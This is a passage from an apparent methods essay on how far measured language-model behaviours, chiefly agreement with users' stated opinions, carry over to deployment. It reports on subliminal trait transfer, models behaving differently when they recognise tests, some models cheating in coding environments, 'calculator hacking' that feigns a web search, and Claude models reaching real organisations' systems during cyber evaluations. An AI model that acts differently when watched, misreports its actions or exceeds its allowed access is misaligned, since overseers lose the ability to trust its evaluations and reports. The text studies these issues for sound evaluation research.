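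Domingues and colleagues trained each misaligned fine-tune and its control with the same seed, and argue that training randomness therefore cannot explain the difference between them. Using the same seed does give both runs the same starting values and order of examples. However, the effect of the data may depend on the seed, as it seems to for Qwen3-30B-Base, and they used only one seed for each model and dataset. Their general conclusion is safer than any single result because it rests on about a hundred pairs of fine-tunes.

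### Numbers that pass on a preference

Subliminal learning is a reason to doubt that the company could list the relevant features of its training data by reading it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any output that referred to the preference and fine-tuned a "student", a second copy of the same model, on the rest. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher that had not been told this, did not.

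van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to actors and politicians. In Qwen2.5-7B, numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump led students to name him in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. It could also go the wrong way: Qwen students trained on numbers from a teacher that loved elephants named elephants less often than the control did.

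Skills can pass between models in this way too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that was very good at counting letters and wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A student trained on these answers improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points. A control student trained with the same prompts, settings and seed, but on answers from the original model, stayed at the original 26.6%.

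These results are a problem for any bounded-disturbance claim whose list covers only the visible content of the data. The company might list praise, opinions, advice and tone. The number sequences contain none of these, so if unlisted factors are assumed to have no effect, the sequences cannot change a preference. Adding items would not help if they were all things a reader could notice. Even a simple statistical classifier that van der Weijden and colleagues trained to tell the teacher's numbers from the control's did barely better than guessing.

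The list omitted the origin of the data. Fine-tuning M on arithmetic exercises generated by a more agreeable version of M might make it more agreeable, even if no exercise contained an opinion.

### Does a different base model prevent it?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student had different base models, and they had a theoretical reason to expect this. If two models begin with the same weights, under certain conditions a training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also moves its weights in the teacher's direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) agrees that shared starting weights are required. It argues that a preference alters a teacher's numbers in an essentially arbitrary way, so only a student with the same internal structure can connect the altered numbers back to the preference.

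If this were always true, the company could fix its list by adding one item: whether a model with the same base as M wrote the training data. The company could check that in its records without finding the hidden signal. *Beyond Owls* supports such a rule. When the student was a Nemotron model with a different base from the teacher's, its accuracy at counting letters was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

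But the rule has exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which preferences passed between different models when the training questions covered many subjects. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models even when the training data were numbers. They used small models from the Pythia family, which let them vary the starting weights and the order of the original training data separately. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any control student did. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19% still did.

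The transfer was usually far smaller between different models. Among the students that exceeded every control, the median rise in the probability of the target animal was 35.3 percentage points for the same model and 0.8 points when both properties differed. But the largest rise in the second group was 61.1 points. So the effect will usually be small when the base model differs, but that difference doesn't justify assuming that there is no effect or that a small e holds in every case. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may be rarer in practice.

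Tang and colleagues also found part of what carries the signal. They replaced the teacher's sequences with independent random numbers that appeared about as often as in the teacher's output. This preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four larger OLMo models. Adding number frequencies to the list would therefore account for most of the effect in some models and very little in others.

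A shared base model is not enough to produce the effect either. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the settings of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A setting called rank limits how complex the addition can be. Qwen students were trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. They named wolves in 20.8% of replies at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Without the system prompt used in training, the rank-32 students named wolves in only 12.9% of replies.

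Nief and colleagues saw no transfer when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, whereas Tang and colleagues, also training all the weights, found transfer in a Pythia model. Both results may be right, since the two teams used different models and training procedures. However, transfer without LoRA in even one model means that subliminal learning is not purely a side effect of LoRA.

Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the teacher's numbers mattered much more than the seed used to train the student. For each preference, van der Weijden and colleagues ran training five times on the same 10,000 examples, so the five runs cover only one dataset generated from such a teacher. To support a claim about flattering customer-service data in general, the company would likewise need several independently produced datasets as well as several training runs.

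### When the vendor can change the model

So far the company has known when M changed, but it may not know if M is a closed model, which customers can use only through the vendor's website or programming interface. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that vendors regularly update such models and have not always announced the updates. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, performance on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60%.

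The vendor can change more than the weights. Most chat products have a hidden system prompt, and they may filter the output, search the web or adapt to the user's earlier conversations. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot reliably attribute the behaviour of a closed product to the language model inside it. In a claim about such a product, "M" refers to whatever the vendor is running under that name.

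Suppose the researcher measures an effect of 12 points in May and 3 points in July, with the same visible prompt and settings. The first result may have been a fluke, but the vendor may also have changed the weights or added a hidden instruction to be candid. The researcher cannot restore u0 to find out, because it includes weights and instructions that the researcher never saw.

A comparison made within one short period is much safer, because alternating prompts with and without the opinion spreads the effects of vendor updates and hardware differences evenly across both conditions. The researcher still cannot assume that the 12-point difference will hold next month. Repeating a fixed set of prompts at intervals can reveal that something has changed, but matching results do not prove that the model is the same, because a change may affect only other prompts.

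Closed models also limit what researchers can learn about training data. The original experiments on subliminal learning mainly used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains models, so nobody outside the company can check whether a setting such as LoRA rank explains the results. Van der Weijden and colleagues report that they had to use open models because the GPT-4.1 fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used is no longer available. If a result in Qwen differs from one in GPT-4.1, they cannot tell whether the original finding was unreliable or the models differ.

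According to Michaelov and colleagues, a closed model is enough to show that some system can do a task, because one recorded success proves it. Most other claims need open weights, which a researcher can download and keep. This fixes the version and lets the researcher control the system prompt, although differences in hardware and software remain. Anyone who must use a closed model should at least record the test dates and the most specific version name the vendor provides.

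A new release, announced or not, resembles another training run with unknown data. A researcher who finds a positive effect in five releases of M has five cases, however many replies they collected from each. Even if releases were random draws, five positive results would be compatible with the effect being absent from up to 45% of releases.

Parikh's tests provide more cases, and all but one of the 106 models shifted towards yes. If those models were a random sample from a population that included future releases, we could be 95% confident that at most about 4.4% of that population would fail to shift that way. But many of the models come from the same families, and a vendor may train its next release specifically to resist users' opinions. It is still reasonable to predict that a new version of M will shift in the same direction when given the same kind of prompt, but there is no comparable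 support for predicting a shift of 12 points.

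## Whether a claim survives deployment

Suppose the vendor doesn't change M's weights and the company puts M into its product. The researcher tested M in short, scripted conversations without tools. In the product, M has a system prompt, a search tool and access to customers' files, and customers return to the same conversation for days. M's replies may also depend on whether the prompt makes the conversation look like a test.

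### Bias that appears with realistic detail

Realistic detail can produce an effect that a simple test misses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate and asked them whether to interview job candidates who differed only in signs of race or gender, such as their names. In a simple version of the task, similar to those in earlier studies, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points at most. They then kept the same instruction but added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B grew to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

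The added details also interacted with each other. When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to answer only yes or no, Meta's description produced gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason step by step first, and returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The last comparison is less clean for Claude because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that rule, so Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.

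Meta's description included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds. These phrases seemed a likely cause of the gaps, but removing them left gaps of similar size. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In the open models, Karvonen and Marks found the directions in the hidden states that correspond to race and gender, and set them to a neutral midpoint. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting they tried, and did not require a list of the contexts that cause bias. Those settings were still simpler than real hiring, since most lacked a detailed job description.

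### Reweighting by the deployed mix

If the researcher knows which kinds of context change the effect, they can predict its average in a product with a different mix. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the example of a treatment that researchers have tested in a randomised trial in Los Angeles. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, they can take the result for each age group and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

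P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z).

The sum runs over the age groups z, and the asterisk marks quantities for New York. For M, z can be the kind of context, and P\*(z) its share of the company's conversations. If d(z) is the average effect that the researcher measured in each kind, subtracting the formula for x = 0 from the formula for x = 1 gives

mean effect in deployment = Σ P\*(z) · d(z).

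Suppose a stated opinion raises M's agreement by 2 points in short chats and by 20 points in long ones. The average then depends on how many of the product's chats are long:

- 10% long chats: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 points
- 60% long chats: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 20 = 12.8 points

Two companies could therefore run the same M and correctly report averages, one more than three times the other. A test in which only one chat in ten was long would badly mislead the second company unless the researcher reported the two effects separately.

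The formula requires a measured effect for every kind of context that occurs in the product. If the researcher tested only short chats, reweighting cannot supply the missing 20 points. The kind of context must also not depend on x. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the formula fails when the treatment changes z, for example when z is a blood marker. The final length of a chat could have this problem, because users may stop sooner when M agrees with them. The researcher should therefore classify chats by their length when the user asks for advice.

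### Unlisted factors within a kind of context

The formula also assumes that long chats in the product are like long chats in the test. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the danger by supposing that researchers in the two cities recorded language skill but not age. Skill doesn't change the treatment's effect, but it correlates with age, which does. A New Yorker may be much older than someone in Los Angeles with the same skill, so the effect at each level of skill can differ between the cities.

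If New Yorkers learn the language earlier and the two cities have the same age distribution, the average from Los Angeles applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the average needs adjusting. The recorded data don't include age, so they can't distinguish between these cases, and someone has to know or assume why the cities differ.

Length could be a similar stand-in for M. Suppose the effect in long chats is 30 points when the chat is about the user's personal life and 10 points when it is about programming. The test had equal numbers of each, so the average was 20 points. In the product, only one long chat in five is personal, so the effect in long chats is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 points. With 60% long chats, the true average across all chats is 9.2 points instead of the predicted 12.8.

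To rely on the prediction, the researcher must assume that within each kind of context, no unlisted factor changes the effect, or that any factor that does is equally common in the test and in the product. This is the assumption behind the bounded-disturbance claim, which the researcher now needs separately for short and long chats. Adding the chat's subject to the list would correct this error, but another unlisted factor might still change the effect among personal chats.

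The small-effect assumption also applies here. If the average effect within each kind differs by at most 5 points between test and product, the weighted average is wrong by at most 5 points, because the weights add up to 1. The effect estimated at 12.8 points could then be as low as 7.8.

Pearl and Bareinboim propose stating such assumptions in a diagram. Arrows connect causes to their effects, and a marker points to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. A researcher who leaves out a marker assumes that the mechanism is the same in both. If every variable has a marker, the experiment provides no information about the new population. M's reply needs a marker if M responds differently to the same opinion when it classifies the conversation as a test.

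### How researchers measure recognition of tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The model labelled as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each of six groups of standard tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. In many of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

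This shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise tests when asked, but not that it considers whether it is being tested while doing a task. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They found such statements in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming, 1.2% of runs on tests for cheating and 0.018% of real conversations.

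A model can also recognise a test without saying so. In its system card for Opus 4.6 (a system card is a company's report on a new model), quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reported that the model voiced suspicions of being tested less than its predecessor did, but further analysis suggested that it could still often distinguish tests from real use. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, still saw many voiced suspicions in early versions of Opus 4.6. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment but did not think its tests had provided much evidence.

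Researchers with access to a model's internal states can check them for signs that it recognises an evaluation. Anthropic did so for Mythos 5.2, whose system card cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading those states reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

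The trend extends beyond one company. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost zero to near the level of American models within months.

### How far recognition changes behaviour

Even if models often recognised tests, it would matter little if they behaved the same way regardless. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic judged that signs of awareness had "only modest behavioral effects". As cheema points out, the 43% for Mythos 5.2 is a share of transcripts and does not show the direction or size of any change in behaviour. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint post from Apollo and OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

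The most direct way to measure the effect is to change what the model believes about its situation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in a programming environment that gave them an obvious opportunity to cheat. In one condition, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%, so its effect depended heavily on the model version.

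This was a few days' work with one added line in one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. The line also told the model that its behaviour mattered, which may have worked as a request to behave well. The rate in real use may differ from 34%, because Fable 5.2 may sometimes have suspected a test even without the line.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Hsu and Arnesen that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, they mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

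The models' success seemed to depend more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. These guesses were not randomly assigned, and some scenarios may have been both harder to interpret and harder to pass. The test cases were also only approximately matched with real ones.

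Suppose stating an opinion raises M's agreement by 4 points when M classifies the conversation as a test and by 14 points when it doesn't. A researcher whose prompts all look like tests to M will measure an effect of 4 points. In a product where M classifies 5% of conversations as tests, the average effect is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 14 = 13.5 points. The researcher can't get this figure by reweighting the test data, because the data include no conversations that M didn't classify as tests. Keeping the prompts identical apart from the opinion doesn't help either, since M classifies both versions as tests. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that "classified as a test" may itself be too broad a category, because the effect could depend on what M infers the test measures.

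### Replaying real conversations

One way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had held with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a model due for release write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the resulting rates as forecasts and compared them with the rates in real use after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

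GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real conversations. But according to Infobae, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that models can detect replays if a simulated tool returns something inconsistent, and that a setting that fools one generation of models may not fool the next.

The forecasts were better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual method, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same, which is hard to beat when many rates hardly change.

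The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues could trace the source of such errors by also using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The mix of conversations must explain any difference between these replays and replays of older conversations, and the surrounding software must explain any difference between these replays and the real rate. The software accounted for most of the largest errors. Without that problem, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This matters for the transport formula, which corrects for a different mix of contexts but not for a model that behaves differently in the same context because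 the test set-up is an imperfect copy of the product.

Tools are the hardest part to copy. An unreleased model cannot safely edit real files or send real requests during a test, so another model has to simulate the tools' responses. In a test on Codex conversations, a model was shown a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

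For M, the company could cut off last month's conversations at a request for advice and run M on each with and without a stated opinion. This would be a controlled comparison in the contexts where customers use M. But the inserted opinion might not fit the conversation. A user who has spent twenty messages comparing mortgages is unlikely to add "I think I should rent" without explanation, and M might respond to the oddity. The company would learn more by using only conversations where the opinion sounds natural, though the comparison would then cover fewer of them.

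Outsiders can rarely do this, because companies keep users' conversations private. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on it correctly identified which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. They were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes another approach, in which the research organisation's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks to assess how well the company's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception.

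### Randomising on live traffic

A company can also run an experiment on its real users. It could ask every participating customer which option they are leaning towards and pass the answer to M for a random half of them. The company randomises what M is told because it cannot randomise which customers have an opinion, and secretly adding opinions to their messages would misrepresent them to M. If M's first reply sides with the customer in 52% of the conversations where M has the answer and in 40% of the others, the 12-point difference is the average effect of giving M that information. The requests and tools are real, and the conversation need not look artificial.

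The result would apply to customers who agreed to take part. Asking for an opinion may also make people think harder before they write. Some will mention their preference anyway, so it will appear in both halves and shrink the measured effect. Later replies are harder to compare than the first, because a customer who dislikes M's answer will write something different next.

Randomisation is easier when the company controls the factor, because it can assign conversations at random to two system prompts, or to an old and a new version of M, during the same week. Comparing this month's version with last month's is much less reliable. In OpenAI's data, the typical change in a rate of misbehaviour during one model's deployment was larger than the change from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues note that system prompt updates and other adjustments during deployment may explain part of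 this variation.

### What logs show about causes

From its logs, the company can learn how often something happens, in which conversations, and whether a forecast was right. It can also find factors that nobody had listed. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures arise only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, and describes how reasoning models can find them from users' responses. For example, if a customer writes "That isn't what I asked you to do", the previous reply is worth checking. This method will miss failures that users don't notice, and a user who likes being agreed with may not complain when M agrees with them.

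Logs are much weaker evidence of what causes a behaviour. Suppose M favours renting in 70% of replies to users with small savings and 30% of replies to everyone else, whether or not they state an opinion. Suppose also that 80% of users who say they should rent have small savings, compared with 40% of other users. In the logs, M will then favour renting in 62% of replies to the first group and 46% of replies to the second. The gap is 16 points even though the stated opinion has no effect.

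If the company compared only users with similar savings, the gap would disappear. But it can do this only if users mention their savings and somebody thinks to look for them. To treat an adjusted comparison as causal, the company has to assume that no factor it left out is still connected with both stating an opinion and the reply. A randomised comparison does not need that assumption.

### A listed condition that was false

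A researcher can also list the right condition and be wrong about whether it holds. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional computer systems. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner. A review of 141,006 runs found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

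The prompt explicitly named isolation, so it was a listed factor. The safety of the exercise depended on it, but neither company had noticed that it was missing. Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not detected the activity themselves.

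The false statement may also have changed the models' behaviour. For most of each run, the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks they might have acted differently if the prompt had told them they had internet access. The incidents alone are not enough to tell, because every affected run included the same false statement. A researcher could find out by running both versions of the prompt in an environment that really is isolated.

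Three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest continued, another concluded despite these signs that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Each model had a different scenario and saw different evidence, so these results don't establish that newer models behave better. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests to be confident of the pattern.

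The company running M could face a milder version of the same problem. If its claim applies only to conversations without a stored user profile, a setting labelled "memory off" does not establish that M receives no profile. The company should inspect the complete prompt that reaches M, and do so again whenever the surrounding software changes.

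## Writing out a claim and testing it: a worked example

Suppose the company asks the researcher to restate "Other things equal, M agrees more often with a user who states an opinion first" so that a stranger could test it. The stranger would need to know exactly which model M refers to, which sentences count as opinions, how to recognise agreement, and where the claim stops applying.

### The model and the contrast

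The researcher has to specify one release of "M" from one provider. Different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Under the guidance, evaluators should record the version, provider, settings and exact test code. The researcher therefore replaces "M" with "release 3 of M, from the vendor's own interface, with reasoning set to low".

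The pilot test used a single sentence, "I think I should rent", but a claim about stating an opinion has to cover other sentences too, and its definition must let other people decide whether a new sentence counts. The researcher defines a stated opinion as one first-person sentence, placed before the request, that names the option the user favours and doesn't ask a question. This includes "I'm leaning towards renting" but excludes "Renting is better, right?", because Parikh's results suggest that it may have the opposite effect.

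For each test prompt, a script picks at random which of the two options the user will favour, so the length and tone of the added sentence can't explain a shift towards that option. The researcher should also report how often M favours the other option. If both rates rise equally, the added sentence has only made M more decisive. To rule out an effect of the repeated word, the researcher would still need a comparison with other edits, such as a paraphrase baseline.

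### Scoring the replies

Another model judges whether each reply favours the named option. Suppose the judge misses a share b of the replies that favour it and wrongly counts a share a of the others. Then

measured effect = (1 − a − b) × true effect.

If a and b are both 5%, a true effect of 12 points will be measured as 10.8. This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same with and without the user's opinion. If the judge can read the user's message, it may be more likely to mark a reply as agreeing when the user has stated an opinion. If 48% of the replies to messages with an opinion do not favour the named option, raising a from 5% to 10% for those messages would add 2.4 points to the measured effect. So the researcher shows the judge only the two options and M's reply, and has people score 400 of the replies as a check.

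### Conditions and contexts

The listed conditions are the company's five system prompts, up to ten earlier exchanges, and temperatures of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The researcher adds that the conversation is in English and that M has no stored profile of the user.

The population is the company's March conversations in which a customer asked M to choose between two options and had not already stated a preference. The script draws 200 of them at random, cuts each off after the request, and runs M on each one with and without an added opinion. It collects 1,000 replies to each version, or 400,000 in total.

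The researcher should first adjust the judge's prompt and fix bugs using other conversations, such as February's. The International Network says that using the same data for tuning and for the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's capabilities. Here, tuning on March's conversations could lead the researcher to choose the judge prompt that makes the effect look largest.

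### The smallest effect and the allowance

With 100,000 replies for each rate, a difference of half a percentage point would be statistically significant, but it might not matter to anyone. Suppose the company would change its product only if an opinion changed at least 5 replies in 100. The researcher then sets 5 percentage points as the smallest effect that counts.

The claim also needs to allow for unlisted factors. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, describes this problem in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). He says it is very difficult to make sure that results reveal much outside a test's specific settings.

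In the pilot, the researcher tried every permitted combination of system prompt, conversation length and temperature, then retested the one with the smallest effect, using 10,000 new replies for each rate. The effect was 12 points, with a margin of error of 1.4. The researcher allows unlisted factors to change the effect by up to 5 points, which gives a lower bound of 12 − 1.4 − 5 = 5.6 points. This allowance applies directly to the effect, so it replaces 2e in the d − 2e bound.

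The 5 points are still a guess. The researcher chose a figure small enough to make the claim useful, but only tests can show whether it is large enough to make the claim true.

### Refutation, amendment and expiry

A researcher who tests hundreds of contexts will find some low figures by chance, so a low figure refutes the claim about every context only if it recurs in new replies from the same context.

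The researcher also has to set the rule for amending the claim before seeing the results. According to *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, a blog post about Yarkoni's critique of psychology, researchers often remember the conditions on a finding only when somebody fails to replicate it. The researcher may add an exception after a failure, but must then test the amended claim on new conversations. The exception has to name something that people can check before they see M's reply. Otherwise the researcher could excuse any failure by attributing it to M's mood.

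The company also needs to know when to stop relying on the result. The claim no longer holds once the model's weights or a system prompt change. To catch changes that the vendor doesn't announce, the company repeats a fixed test every week. A check at the 95% level will raise a false alarm about once in 20 weeks, so the statement requires two alarms in a row.

### The finished statement

The researcher dates the following statement 1 April and gives a copy to someone outside the team before running the tests.

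1. This claim concerns release 3 of M, from the vendor's own interface, with reasoning set to low and no stored user profile.
2. A customer asks M, in English, to choose between two options. The claim compares this request with the same request after an opinion, meaning one first-person sentence that names the option the customer favours and asks nothing. A script picks that option at random.
3. The outcome is the share of replies that favour the named option, according to the attached judge model and prompt. The judge sees the two options and the reply. A reply that favours neither option does not count as favouring the named one.
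4. The claim covers the company's five system prompts, up to ten earlier exchanges, and temperatures of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0.
5. In every context that meets these conditions, the opinion raises the share by at least 5 points. This assumes that factors missing from the statement change the pilot effect of 12 points by no more than 5.
6. In the company's March conversations where a customer requested such a choice without having stated a preference, the mean effect is at least 5 points, and the effect is positive in at least 80% of conversations. The test uses 200 of them, drawn at random.
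7. A single context refutes item 5 if the 95% interval for its effect lies wholly below 5 points in a first test and again in a repeat. Item 6 is false if the interval for either figure lies wholly below its threshold. The test supports item 6 only if both intervals lie wholly above.
8. An exception must name a condition that people can check before M replies. It applies only to tests on new conversations, and the old version stays on record with its result. If exceptions remove more than 10% of the conversations in item 6, the company withdraws the claim.
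9. The claim lapses if the vendor changes M's weights, if the company changes a system prompt, adds a tool or turns on user profiles, or if two weekly checks in a row show a changed effect. It lapses on 30 September in any case.

### Invented results

All the figures in this table are invented. In the first six rows, each rate comes from 2,000 replies about the same 100 decisions, and the margins cover chance variation in the replies but not uncertainty from the choice of decisions. The researcher tested the fourth wording twice, with similar results, and the table gives the second result. Both fine-tunes used the same customer-service data but different random seeds, and the researcher tested them with the first wording.

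| Test | Favours named option, no opinion | Favours named option, with opinion | Effect in points (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, "I think I should rent" | 40% | 52% | 12 (±3.1) |
| M, "I'm leaning towards renting" | 40% | 50% | 10 (±3.1) |
| M, "Renting seems best to me" | 40% | 47% | 7 (±3.1) |
| M, "You may disagree, but I think I should rent" | 40% | 41% | 1 (±3.0) |
| First fine-tune | 44% | 53% | 9 (±3.1) |
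| Second fine-tune | 43% | 46% | 3 (±3.1) |
| M, 200 March conversations | 39% | 47% | 8 (±1.0) |

In the March sample, the effect was clearly positive in 172 conversations and clearly negative in 14. In the remaining 14 conversations, the margin of error included zero.

### Four readings of the same table

The bounded-disturbance claim, item 5, is false. "You may disagree, but I think I should rent" meets the definition of an opinion, and the interval for its effect runs from −2 to 4 points. The effect is 11 points below the pilot's, more than twice the allowance. The 14 reversed conversations would also refute the claim if a repeat gave the same results. The stricter assumption that unlisted factors have no effect fails even without the fourth wording, because the 5-point gap between the first and third wordings is larger than its margin of error.

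A comparative claim holds for some conditions. With everything else fixed, an opinion raised M's agreement with each of the first three wordings and in the first fine-tune. It had no clear effect with the fourth wording or in the second fine-tune. This result is still useful to someone who plans to use one of the first three wordings in similar conversations, but the table can't show whether a fifth wording would also raise agreement.

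The results support the population claim, item 6. The mean effect is between 7 and 9 points, and the effect is clearly positive in 86% of the sampled conversations, with an interval from 80.4% to 90.5%. This result is only just above the threshold. The researcher should also report that the effect clearly reversed in 7% of the sample, with an interval from about 4% to 11.5%. The population result is the most useful one in the table for a company that wants to know how opinions affect its replies overall, but it would mislead a customer whose conversation is one of the reversals.

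Someone who attributes a tendency to M could say that "You may disagree" masked the push towards agreement. The table contains no independent evidence for this. To test it, the researcher would need to add those words to the other wordings and see whether the effects of those wordings also shrink. If M responds to the whole sentence as an invitation to disagree, positing a hidden push adds nothing to the measured result.

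The reversed conversations may also share a factor that the statement doesn't list. Suppose that the customer had earlier asked M to argue the other side in 11 of the 14 reversed conversations, compared with 6 of the remaining 186. The researcher can delete the request from those 17 conversations and insert it into others. If the effect changes as expected, version 2 of the claim can exclude conversations with such requests, which make up 8.5% of the sample and so fall within the 10% limit. The researcher must test version 2 on April's conversations, because the exception was based on March's results.

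The two fine-tunes can't refute the statement, because it stops applying when the weights change. But their effects differ by 6 points, with a margin of about 4.4, even though only the random seed differed. This gives the company a reason to write and test a new statement for any fine-tune it plans to use.

### Asking other people for disturbances

The researcher wrote the list of conditions, so they are badly placed to see what it lacks. A better test is to give the statement, without the results, to people who had no part in writing it, such as customer-support staff, a few customers and a researcher from another company. Each person proposes changes they think could alter the effect but that the statement doesn't mention. One might suggest having the customer write in capitals, and another might suggest having the customer mention a partner who disagrees.

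The researcher should test all the proposals or a random selection. Testing only the plausible ones would again let the author of the list decide what matters. For each proposal, the researcher makes the change in both versions of the prompt and measures the effect again. With 2,000 replies for each rate, the margin of error on a change in the effect is about 4.3 points, which is too wide to judge whether the change is within an allowance of 5 points. Proposals that look important therefore need a second test with 10,000 replies for each rate, which reduces the margin to about 1.9 points.

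The record should include every proposal, who made it, the exact wording of the change and the result. Suppose the panel proposes 40 factors and 3 of them, or 7.5%, change the effect by more than 5 points. The 95% interval for that share runs from about 2% to 20%. If similar people make similar proposals for the same release of M, we can expect a share in that range to matter. The researcher can list the three factors in the next version of the claim and recruit a new panel. If the new panel makes 60 proposals and none of them matters, the 95% upper limit on the share is about 5%, by the rule of three.

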